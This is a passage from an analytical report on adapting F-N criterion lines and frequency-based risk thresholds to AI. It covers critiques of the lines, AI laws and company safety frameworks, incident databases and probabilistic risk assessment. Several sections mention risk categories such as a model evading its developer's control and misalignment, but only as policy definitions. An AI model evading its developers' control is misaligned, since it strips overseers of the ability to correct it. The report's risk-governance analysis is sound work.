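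A slope of 2 also gives very large weights to deaths in large accidents. Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, starts from a value of 7 million Swiss francs for preventing a single death. With α = 2, each death in an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as 7 billion francs, and the whole accident as 7 trillion. With α = 3, the accident counts as 7,000 trillion francs, although the world produces less than 100 trillion a year. Høj recommends estimating the indirect consequences of large accidents instead of representing them with a slope. This seems right where the consequences are known, and it would show the reasons for any extra weight.

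### Evans and Verlander's objection

Evans and Verlander (1997) made a more basic objection in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* They argued that criterion lines, neutral as well as steep, can lead to unreasonable conclusions and are inconsistent.

The unreasonable conclusions arise because the verdict depends on only one point on the curve. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, a later summary by Evans and Høj (2023), explains this with a ratio, v. The analyst divides F(N) by the limit at each N, and v is the largest result. The system passes if v is at most 1.

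Two invented systems can be compared with the line 0.01/N. System X has one possible accident, which kills 100 people and has a frequency of 0.00012 a year. System Y lies exactly on the line from 1 to 100 deaths, and none of its accidents kills more than 100 people. It has a fatal accident about once in 100 years. Half of these accidents kill one person, and one in a hundred kills 100 people.

| | System X | System Y |
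|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio of curve to line, v | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Verdict | Fails | Passes |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.012 | 0.052 |
| Expected value of deaths squared, per year | 1.2 | 1.95 |

X fails because its frequency at 100 deaths is 20% above the limit of 0.0001. Y passes, although it has more than four times as many expected deaths. Aversion to disasters does not justify this result either. Squaring the death toll of each accident gives large accidents much more weight, but Y is still worse. Cubing it gives frequency-weighted totals of about 149 for Y and 120 for X. X is worse only when the exponent is close to six or higher.

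Høj gives a similar example of two systems that barely pass. One has a single possible accident and 0.01 expected deaths a year, while the other follows the line at every whole number of deaths and has 0.075.

Inconsistency is the more serious problem, according to the summary by Evans and Høj. If two systems are each just tolerable, they should still be just tolerable when a regulator assesses them together and adds their limits. The summary's counterexample uses the line 1/N. One system kills ten people at a time, 0.1 times a year, and the other kills 100 people at a time, 0.01 times a year. Each is exactly on the line, so v is 1 for both. The combined limit is 2/N, which allows events with at least ten deaths 0.2 times a year. Together the systems cause such events only 0.11 times a year, so v drops to 0.55. The combined system appears to be well within the limit, even though neither system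 has changed.

Assessing two systems together rather than separately could change whether they pass. If both frequencies were 50% higher, each system would fail alone with v = 1.5, but the two would pass together with v = 0.825. If the regulator instead kept the limit at 1/N for the combined system, the pair would fail at the original frequencies with v = 1.1, and the owner could pass by asking for two separate assessments. DNV GL warns of a similar effect in shipping. Applying the same limit to every ship is stricter for large ships and could lead owners to replace one large ship with several smaller ones, which might increase the total risk.

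Evans and Verlander proposed minimising expected disutility, the average harm from accidents. It is calculated like expected deaths, except that the analyst can replace the number of deaths with another measure of harm. Someone averse to disasters could use the square of the number of deaths. With either measure, the whole curve contributes to the total. If two systems are both within their limits, or both over them, adding their totals and adding their limits gives the same verdict.

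Expected disutility solves the inconsistency, but someone still has to choose how harm depends on the death toll. The advantage is that this choice is explicit, so people can dispute it directly. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's argument that no function of N can represent an accident's effect on society applies here too.

### Guidelines and other measures

One reply to Evans and Verlander is that regulators rarely use a line as a strict test. HSE describes its criteria as "merely guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense", and says in its circular that it did not enforce reductions in risks that were purely societal. DNV GL recommends using lines to find places where reducing risk might be worth the cost. In the example above, an inspector who treated the line as a guide would probably not close system X for being 20% over it, especially since estimates of rare accidents are often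 off by much more than 20%.

ALARP also makes it less important that Y passes. Y lies far above the lower British line, so its operator would still have to adopt any measure whose cost was not grossly disproportionate. Since Y has more expected deaths than X, more measures would probably be worthwhile for Y. This defends the whole British scheme well but the line less well, because the sensible answer comes from the cost test, which uses expected deaths. Using expected deaths is the simplest version of what Evans and Verlander recommended.

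The ratio v measures how far a curve is from the line, and it shows that X exceeds the line only slightly. It still ranks Y as the better system, though, because v depends on a single point. HSE's circular used measures that cover the whole curve, including expected deaths. It put the upper boundary at 75,000 and the lower one at 520. If these are deaths per million years, they equal 0.075 and 0.00052 deaths a year, and the upper figure matches a curve that follows the British line from 1 to 1,000 deaths. X and Y would both fall between the boundaries, with Y nearer the top, which is more reasonable.

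Lewis saw little benefit in setting a limit on expected deaths, partly because expected deaths don't show the sizes of accidents, and knew of no organisation that had such a limit. DNV GL later found that Austria and France used 0.001 expected deaths a year as a negligible level for a road tunnel. A regulator could use expected deaths to decide whether a risk is tolerable and still publish the F-N curve to show how large the accidents could be.

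### Why one plant's line does not fit a worldwide technology

When the Dutch authorities tried to apply their line for industrial installations to the risk that Schiphol airport poses to its neighbours, the airport greatly exceeded it. DNV GL concluded that the line was unsuitable for an airport, not that the airport's risk was unacceptable. A larger activity usually has more accidents but may also bring more benefits, which a fixed line does not reflect.

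Some organisations have therefore scaled their lines. A British advisory committee scaled its criteria for ports by the tonnage of dangerous goods, and one oil and gas company scales its lines by the value of its assets. Lewis warns that a company can misuse such scaling to keep its facilities on the tolerable side of the line. Choosing a measure of size would also be hard for AI. Koessler and colleagues list the technology's general-purpose nature among the arguments against AI risk thresholds.

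It is also unclear what should count as one activity. HSE's criterion covers a "single major industrial activity", which can be a chemical site under one company's control or an entire cross-country pipeline. But Pipeline & Gas Journal reports that the British standards body applies the same criteria to each kilometre of pipeline, so a 100-kilometre pipeline is allowed accidents 100 times as often as if they applied to its whole length. For transport routes, Sandia National Laboratories recommends applying limits to the whole route rather than to each unit of distance. The same pipeline could therefore pass or fail depending on whether the analyst assesses it as a whole or by the kilometre.

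The Dutch line shows how a limit for one site can depend on the number of sites. TU Delft describes a national limit that a committee on flood defences proposed:

E + kσ ≤ 100β

E is the expected number of deaths a year, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the yearly number varies. The committee proposed k = 3 to give this variation extra weight. The factor β is higher for activities that people choose or benefit from.

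Two systems can both have 0.01 expected deaths a year but differ in σ. If the first kills one person at a time with a probability of 0.01, its σ is about 0.1. If the second kills 100 people at a time with a probability of 0.0001, its σ is about 1.0. (TU Delft's table gives 0.1000 for the second system because its formula multiplies by N instead of N².) The left side of the limit is therefore about 0.31 for the first system and 3.01 for the second.

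With β = 0.03, the national limit is 3. Suppose there are M independent sites, each with a probability p of an accident that kills N people. The national standard deviation is then about N × √(Mp). If E is small enough to ignore, 3 × N × √(Mp) must be no more than 3, so p must be no more than 1/(M × N²). With 1,000 sites, the limit on p is 0.001/N², which is the Dutch line. The slope of 2 comes from the standard deviation, and C depends on the number of sites. With 10,000 sites, C would be 0.0001. For the roughly 100 flood-prone areas in the Netherlands, TU Delft uses a higher β and gets C = 0.11, a line about 110 times more lenient than the one for an industrial plant.

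By the same calculation, the limit for all 1,000 industrial sites together is 1/N². Applying the single-site limit of 0.001/N² to a whole technology in the Netherlands would therefore be a thousand times stricter than that national limit. Giving each user of a technology a separate limit of 0.001/N² would be far too lenient if there were millions of users. A worldwide line would need its own total limit and a rule for dividing it among countries, companies or systems.

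Dividing the limit also works only if accidents at different sites are independent, and accidents involving copies of the same software may not be. For example, 1,000 hospitals might use the same AI system, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of a fault that kills ten people, which puts each hospital exactly on the Dutch line. If the faults are independent, the country can expect one such accident about every 100 years. If one bad update causes the fault everywhere at once, the country has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of losing 10,000 people in a single event. The combined line of 1/N² allows an event that large only once in 100 million years, so the risk is 1,000 times the combined limit even though each hospital meets its own.

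## Do AI laws and company policies set such a line?

No AI law or company policy appears to set a criterion line, and as of December 2026 there seems to be no official F-N curve for AI either. Several laws and policies define how large a disaster must be to count as catastrophic, but they set no limit on how often one may happen. California's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured has become common.

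### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues give an example of a risk threshold in which an AI system must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. A threshold can be one pair of likelihood and severity values or a series of pairs, so a criterion line on an F-N diagram is also a risk threshold.

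A model that reaches a capability threshold needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. With suitable tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without a person directing each step. OpenAI could reach this conclusion by evaluating the model. To apply a risk threshold, it would also have needed to estimate how many attackers would use Astra, how often they would succeed and how much harm they would do.

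Capabilities are only a proxy for risk, which also depends on attackers and on how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues noticed that companies setting capability thresholds in 2024 mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and paid little attention to how likely the harm was. They recommend first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then using that to work out the capability threshold.

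In an invented example, a regulator decides that AI may add at most 0.0001 a year to the frequency of attacks with more than 50 deaths. Analysts think 20 groups a year will attempt such an attack. A model at one level of capability raises each group's chance of success by one in a million, which adds 0.00002 a year and is within the limit. A model at the next level raises it by one in 100,000, which adds 0.0002 and is over the limit, so the capability threshold belongs between the two levels. Safeguards that stop nine out of ten groups from using the more capable model would cut that to 0.00002. But nobody knows the number of groups with much confidence, and if there are 200 instead of 20, even the less capable model is over the limit.

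### Arguments for and against risk thresholds

The main argument for risk thresholds is that they concern the harm itself. They also put different dangers on one scale. A company that sets capability thresholds separately for biology and hacking might be 100 times stricter about one than the other without realising it. Koessler and colleagues admit that risk estimates could reveal this without a threshold. A threshold adds a commitment, because a company that has to name the acceptable risk before it sees the estimate can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is fine. Risk thresholds also let companies look for cheaper or better safety measures, which is useful while the technology is changing quickly.

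The main argument against risk thresholds is that the estimates are unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence about attackers. Another objection is that AI has too many uses for a developer to foresee or be responsible for. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can specify which effects count, much as courts require more than causation before holding someone liable.

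Companies also have a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors and asking different people to estimate different steps of an attack. This would help, but low estimates are harder to detect for rare disasters than for common accidents, because there are few events to check them against. If a company puts the frequency of a disaster at one in 10,000 a year and the true figure is one in 1,000, there is still a 99% chance of no disaster in the next ten years.

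The last objection is that someone has to make difficult value judgements, such as how much to spend to save a life or how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. This is true, but companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, at least until the estimates improve. A company that crosses one might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests with outside evaluators. HSE uses its own lines in a similar way. Koessler and colleagues also suggest starting with harms that are relatively easy to measure, such as deaths. They warn against neglecting discrimination, disinformation and societal disruption, which need suitable measures first. This order is sensible as long as work on the other harms does follow.

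Even a threshold for deaths needs a defined period, area and set of scenarios. A period of 12 months would suit a company's business cycle, but it could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. Koessler and colleagues think the area may have to be the whole world, because people use the models everywhere. The right threshold also depends on how many scenarios it covers. American regulators once limited the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three hazards, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. Applying the combined limit to each hazard separately would have allowed about three times as much risk.

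### What companies have done since 2024

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. They could base these thresholds on capabilities, risk estimates or other factors, and most have used capabilities. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, some companies treat a threshold as the point at which to stop development or release, while others set a series of thresholds that each require stronger safeguards. This difference makes it difficult for outsiders to compare the companies' thresholds.

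*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria. One group of criteria covered risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept. Meta scored highest on this group at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%. No company stated a maximum probability for the harm it wanted to prevent.

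These scores measure what companies wrote down rather than how they behave, and the grading scheme came from earlier work by a member of the team. The scheme's criteria also included risk tolerance stated as a product of severity and probability, a definition that Kaplan and Garrick rejected. But no company published even a simple pair of numbers, such as 1,000 deaths and one in a million a year, which would have given outsiders something to check.

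Some of the policies were fairly specific about severity. For example, xAI's threshold for misuse was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Google DeepMind, by contrast, referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms. It also set no acceptance criteria for misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) because it considered its thresholds in that area exploratory.

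OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was revising that policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

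In the newer document, OpenAI goes further than the policies of 2025 by saying that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It will deploy a model only if the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels". It gives no number for these levels, and the tiers in its assessments describe capabilities, so outsiders have no published limit to compare the estimates with.

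Anthropic (2026) is similarly vague about likelihood in its policy proposals for governments. It recommends California's definition of a catastrophe and describes how an agency might restrict models that pose a "significant risk" of one, but doesn't say how likely a catastrophe must be for the risk to count as significant.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Many developers assess marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a new model and the risk in some baseline situation. This makes sense for dangers that existed before AI, since a developer is not responsible for every cyberattack. On an F-N diagram, marginal risk is the vertical gap between the curve with the model and the curve without it.

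Logarithmic axes make that gap hard to judge. Koessler and colleagues insist on stating the increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. On a logarithmic scale, both increases would look the same. An analyst could plot the difference between the curves instead, but the difference is negative wherever AI prevents more accidents than it causes, and a logarithmic axis cannot show negative values.

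The choice of baseline matters even more. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists four baselines that developers have used: human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. If the baseline moves with each new model, total risk can keep rising while every model passes. For example, suppose each new model may add at most 0.0001 a year to the frequency of events with more than 50 deaths, compared with the company's previous model. Twenty models could each add that much and pass, together adding 0.002 a year, or one event every 500 years. If the baseline were a world without any of the company's models, the second model would fail.

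A comparison with competitors has a similar flaw, because each company can justify a risk by pointing to the risks that others take. A fixed baseline avoids both problems. OpenAI uses one for biological and chemical weapons, asking how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. This comparison still assesses what the model can do rather than how often harm would occur.

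### A vertical line at 50 people

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The definition covers only certain causes, including help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control.

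When New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in 2025, it set a higher casualty threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured, or alternatively at least $1 billion in damage. The governor signed the act after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found casualty or economic thresholds of this size in all the American bills it reviewed.

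In October 2026, Anthropic was promoting a federal bill with the same figures as California's. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

The table compares these figures with HSE's criterion for a major industrial site.

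| Law or policy | People harmed | Financial loss | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | At least 100 killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | "Unreasonable" |
| Draft federal bill, power to block a model | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Foreseeable and imminent |
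| OpenAI, 2025 policy | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No figure |
| OpenAI, 2026 policy | More than 50 killed | $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" |
| xAI, 2025 policy | More than 100 killed | Over $1 billion | No figure |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 policy | "Severe harm" | Not defined | "Heightened" |
| HSE, one industrial site | At least 50 killed | None | 1 in 5,000 a year |

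On an F-N diagram, a threshold such as 50 deaths is a vertical line, and only events to its right are large enough to count. An activity's curve might cross that line at a frequency of once in ten years or once in ten million years. The threshold provides no basis for preferring one frequency to the other, but a criterion line can separate them.

For the invented AI service at the start of this report, events with more than 50 deaths have a frequency of 0.00101 a year, or about one every 990 years. The toxic release and the epidemic are large enough to meet California's definition. The hospital fault, with 40 deaths, is too small unless it also seriously injures at least 11 other people. But the definition has no frequency limit, so it can't be used to decide whether one such disaster every 990 years is acceptable. HSE's criterion starts at almost the same severity and does include a frequency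 limit, which the service would exceed by a factor of five. However, that limit is meant for one industrial site and is the wrong one for a worldwide service.

The vertical line also only approximates the American definitions. They count serious injuries as well as deaths, so an incident with five deaths can qualify if another 46 people are seriously injured. A cyberattack that destroys $1 billion of property and kills nobody also qualifies, although it cannot be plotted on the diagram. The thresholds equate $1 billion of damage with about 50 casualties, or $20 million per casualty.

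SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. The law does not forbid developers to create such a risk, as a regulator's vertical cut-off would.

### Are words enough?

A defender of these laws could say that "foreseeable and material" does limit likelihood, but in words instead of a number. Courts apply such words all the time, and a precise frequency would be hard to defend when the estimates are so poor. This is a fair argument for SB 53, because including an unlikely scenario in a published framework takes little work.

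The word "material" is a weak basis for a power to block a model, because a company and a regulator might disagree about its meaning by a factor of 1,000. The word "imminent" in the federal bill adds another difficulty, because it describes when a disaster might happen more than how likely it is. A model might create a steady 1 in 100 chance each year of an event that kills thousands of people. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such event would be almost 10%, but the event might never count as imminent.

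Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) quotes the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who called the conditions for intervention an "absurdly high bar". Officials would also have to show that nothing else could prevent the catastrophe. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the thresholds came directly from California law and would not stop the government from using its other powers. He accepted that it might be time to re-evaluate the thresholds.

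Cimino explained where the number came from but not why it suits a different purpose. In California, the 50-person threshold helps determine which risks a company must plan for and disclose, whereas in the draft bill it limits when the government may act. Lowering it to ten people would cover smaller disasters, but officials still wouldn't know how likely a disaster has to be before they may act.

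The European Union's AI Act sets a much lower threshold. Its definition of a serious incident includes any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to a person's health. On the diagram, this threshold is a vertical line at N = 1, with every fatal event on or to the right of it. The definition also covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It includes no frequency because regulators apply it to incidents that have already happened.

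For future risks, the EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models comes closer to a criterion line than anything in the American laws. Developers who follow it must apply criteria for accepting risk and add a safety margin for uncertainty. They can express their estimates as a probability distribution, or as a range of probabilities paired with a range of damage in euros. A developer could therefore comply by drawing something like an F-N curve, but the code sets no common limit to judge it against.

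### Who should choose the frequency?

Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the line, because the risk falls largely on people outside the company. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration already sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures at one in a billion per flight-hour, and manufacturers have to meet it. AI companies have so far made the choice themselves, with little outside involvement. Stelling and colleagues gave them almost all zeros for seeking guidance or public input on how much risk to accept.

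Another reason is that no single company controls the total risk. If five developers each accept a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a disaster, and the risks are independent, the public faces about a 1-in-200 chance per year. Each developer can keep to its own limit even if nobody has decided that the total is acceptable. Only a body with authority over all of them can limit the total.

Regulators would need enough expertise to check companies' estimates and perhaps to make their own, and a government could misuse a vague power to block models. Anthropic therefore offers an option in which the agency could act only if the developer's assessment or an independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, or if the required assessments were missing or inadequate. The agency could not act on its own assessment of risk. This would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but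 it would leave the developer or the evaluator to decide what "significant" means. A published frequency limit would also restrain the agency, without leaving that decision to the developer or the evaluator.

Existing practice offers little help in choosing the number. Koessler and colleagues describe three common methods: looking at risks people already accept, copying another industry, and comparing costs with benefits. Copying is the easiest, but the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. Shipping regulators have tried comparing costs with benefits, using company revenue to represent the benefits to society. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.

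An AI regulator could start with a single point, as the British line did, rather than draw a whole line at once. It could keep the 50-person mark that American lawmakers have already chosen and attach a provisional frequency to it for all developers combined. Companies would then have to argue about a number, and the public could see how much risk it was being asked to accept.

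## What evidence is there for drawing the curve for AI?

To apply even one frequency limit, such as a limit on events with more than 50 deaths, analysts need to estimate how often AI causes such events. They could base the estimate on records of past incidents, a model of how disasters might happen, or forecasts. The records mostly cover small events, at the left of the diagram, and the most careful forecasts cover one fairly small event and one enormous one. There is very little evidence about the sizes in between.

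### Incident records

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports, mainly news stories, about harm involving AI. Anyone can submit a report, and editors review it. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the same incidents by type of risk and by severity. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the tracker's data as of 10 June 2026, when it held 1,498 incidents.

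| Domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 2% |

To draw an F-N curve from these incidents, an analyst needs a death toll for each one. *CSETv0*, an early classification in the AI Incident Database by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), records whether anyone died but not how many. It marks eight incidents "true" and 92 "false", which is enough to estimate F(1) but no other point. The severity ratings don't help, because "severe" could mean that a few people died or almost died.

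CSET's later version, described in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, collects the right kind of data for a curve. It records how many people died in each incident and counts injuries separately, and two annotators classify each incident independently.

The MIT tracker covers more incidents but rates severity in broad bands. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, which presents results from a survey of experts, shows a version of the scale in which one band covers 1 to 99 deaths, the next goes up to a million, and the last covers everything above that. An analyst could use these ratings to plot F(1), F(100) and F(1,000,001), but not the frequency of events that meet California's threshold of more than 50 deaths, which falls inside the 1-to-99 band. The tracker also includes some numbers of people, but Giudici and colleagues warn that severity information in incident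 databases is often noisy or missing.

The language model also makes mistakes. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes spot checks in which about 20% of incidents seemed to have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. With a one-point error, an accident that killed 20 people could be recorded as one that killed hundreds. Ratings for deaths are probably better than average, because Mylius, who developed the tool, found fewer differences for harms that people can count. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since reported that the tool agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other.

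### The Boeing 737 Max

Some of the best-known fatal incidents killed one person each, including a Tesla crash in 2016 and an Uber test-car crash in 2018. The clearest case with many deaths is the Boeing 737 Max. The AI Incident Database's *Boeing* page lists a crash in October 2018 that killed 189 people after faulty sensor data caused an automated system, MCAS, to keep pushing the plane's nose down. The OECD's *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020) counts this crash and a second one in March 2019 as a single incident with 346 deaths.

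Counting two related crashes as one incident or two changes the curve. If a ten-year record contains crashes with 189 and 157 deaths and no other large accidents, counting them separately makes F(150) equal to 0.2 a year and F(200) equal to zero. Counting them as one incident makes F(150) equal to 0.1 a year, and the curve stays at that height up to 346 deaths. The average is 34.6 deaths a year either way. Pattenden's rule for explosions, which treats a chain as one event only if people have no time to escape, would make these two events, since airlines had months to ground the planes after the first crash. But someone studying the reliability of the software might reasonably count one fault.

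Either crash also may not belong on a diagram for AI. The OECD's monitor includes MCAS because it makes automated decisions from sensor data, but a thermostat does that too. CSET tells its annotators to answer "maybe" when they can't easily distinguish AI from an ordinary automated system. Leaving out the 737 Max would remove the largest accident in the example, and the curve might then end at a few deaths instead of hundreds.

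### How the records distort a curve

The number of incidents in a database depends on how dangerous each use of AI is, how much people use it, and how often someone notices and reports the harm. The Stanford AI Index counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) calls such figures severe underestimates, partly because companies have commercial reasons not to report harm. That may well be true of the totals, but the increase alone doesn't show that AI became more dangerous, because people also used it more and journalists paid it more attention.

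Driverless cars in California offer a rare chance to check the AI Incident Database against mandatory reports. Companies that test the cars there must report their mileage to the Department of Motor Vehicles, and must report any collisions within ten days. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared these reports with the database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most four driverless-car incidents a month, while the department had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two was 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together. Allowing for late news reports raised it to 0.199 at most, which was not statistically significant.

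Abraham and colleagues also used each source to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. The database alone therefore gave almost no information about which phase the official reports indicated. However, most collisions are minor, and journalists are much less likely to miss a death than a minor collision, so the comparison is stronger evidence against using the database to count collisions than against using it to count deaths.

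Uneven reporting can also change the slope of an F-N curve. Suppose AI causes ten accidents a year with one death each, and one accident every ten years with 100 deaths. F(1) is then 10.1 and F(100) is 0.1, so a straight line between the two points has a slope of about −1. If the database includes every large accident but only a tenth of the small ones, F(1) drops to 1.1 and the slope becomes about −0.5, which makes large accidents seem more common relative to small ones than they are.

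An F-N curve shows frequency per year, so an analyst can draw one for past years without knowing the mileage. Estimating next year's risk does require the mileage if use is growing quickly, because the same danger per mile then causes more crashes a year. In California, the number of incidents in the database was roughly flat, while the rate per million miles seemed to fall. Abraham and colleagues attribute the number of incidents to growing use rather than worsening safety. The fall in the rate may be chance, though, because a trend at least that large would appear about 27% of the time if the rate hadn't changed.

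Most uses of AI have no equivalent of mileage. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to estimate use from the number of people who had bookmarked the software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Companies often have better failure data, but Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, note that much of it is proprietary and that researchers usually measure a chatbot's reliability by its error rate per task, not by failures over time. To convert one into the other, an analyst would need to know how many tasks the chatbot does in a given period. For example, if a chatbot gives one dangerous answer per million medical questions and people ask it a billion a year, it gives 1,000 dangerous answers a year. If one in 1,000 of those leads to a death, the chatbot causes one death a year.

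Causation is especially hard to establish for suicide, because many things can contribute to it. Williams and Scurrell include a 14-year-old who died in February 2024 after using an AI companion that, they write, encouraged dependency and ignored signs of suicidal thoughts. Such cases have led to lawsuits. CSET asks its annotators whether there is a direct and clear link between the technology and the harm, and lets them answer "maybe". Its definition of AI harm requires a direct link, and not every incident in the AI Incident Database meets that definition, according to the database's *CSETv1 Charts*. An analyst could draw one curve for the clear cases and a second that adds the "maybe" cases. The gap between them would show how much the result depends on judgements about causation.

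The records can't rule out rare disasters either. If ten years pass without an event that kills at least 1,000 people, the true frequency could still be as high as 0.3 a year, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing none. Even this limit holds only if the risk stayed the same throughout. The AI systems of 2026 can do far more than those of 2018, so for a new model the relevant record may be only a year long. One year without such an event rules out only frequencies above about three a year.

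Abraham and colleagues conclude that current incident reporting can't give exact likelihoods. They think experts can still use it to judge whether a type of incident is rare, spreading or persistent, as public-health agencies do with incomplete data on disease. Those judgments would help a regulator decide where to intervene, but they don't provide a frequency to plot.

### Models of what could happen

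Engineers dealt with the same problem in nuclear power by calculating the frequency of accidents that had not happened. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of that method for general-purpose AI. The assessor first looks for hazards in a system's capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use. The assessor then traces how each hazard could lead to harm in society, estimates the likelihood and severity of that harm, and records the evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the estimates into a risk report card.

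The estimates are ranges that may each cover a factor of ten, because there isn't enough evidence for exact figures. An assessor might decide that a scenario has a frequency between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year and would kill between 100 and 1,000 people. Its expected deaths could then be from 0.01 to 1 a year. A list of such scenarios could still produce an F-N curve with a wide band around it. That would be enough to judge the risk against a criterion line if the whole band lay above or below the line.

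Older risk assessments often combined the failure rates of separate parts. A power network has generators, transformers and circuit breakers, and engineers know or can estimate how often each one fails. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can divide a neural network into parts in this way. Its behaviour can also change with further training or a new release, and it may fail in ways its designers did not foresee. Frequency estimates for AI therefore depend much more on expert judgement than those for a power network.

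Treating dependent steps as independent can cause very large errors. Suppose an attack has four steps, and groups of attackers have, on average, a 10% chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. But if one group in ten can complete every step and the others can't complete any, the average for each step is still 10%, and the chance of completing all four is also 10%. With 20 attempts a year, the estimate rises from 0.002 successful attacks a year to two.

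AI could make such dependence more common, because a single way around a model's safeguards may give attackers help with all four steps. Analysts can allow for this by asking how likely each step is if the earlier ones have succeeded. In the example, these probabilities would be 10% for the first step and 100% for the others. The method is sound, but an expert may find it hard to imagine how capable a group must be if it has already reached the fourth step. The number of attempts can also depend on whether earlier ones succeed, since a successful attack may attract imitators or lead defenders to fix the weakness it exploited.

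The other main limitation is that the list of scenarios can leave out ones nobody has thought of. Wisakanto and colleagues try to reduce this gap by working systematically through a system's abilities, which should find more hazards than a list of familiar worries. No search can show that the list is complete, so they recommend leaving ample room in the estimate for unforeseen risks. Kaplan and Garrick's row for "other" scenarios serves the same purpose, but part of their evidence for its size was that none of the missing scenarios had happened yet, which is hardly evidence at all for a model released last month.

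Despite these problems, a written model has an advantage over a bare forecast, because a critic who thinks the result is too low can find the step responsible and dispute it.

### The forecasting panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of one such survey, run from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Two of the survey's questions are relevant to an F-N curve. Others asked about cybercrime losses and democratic backsliding.

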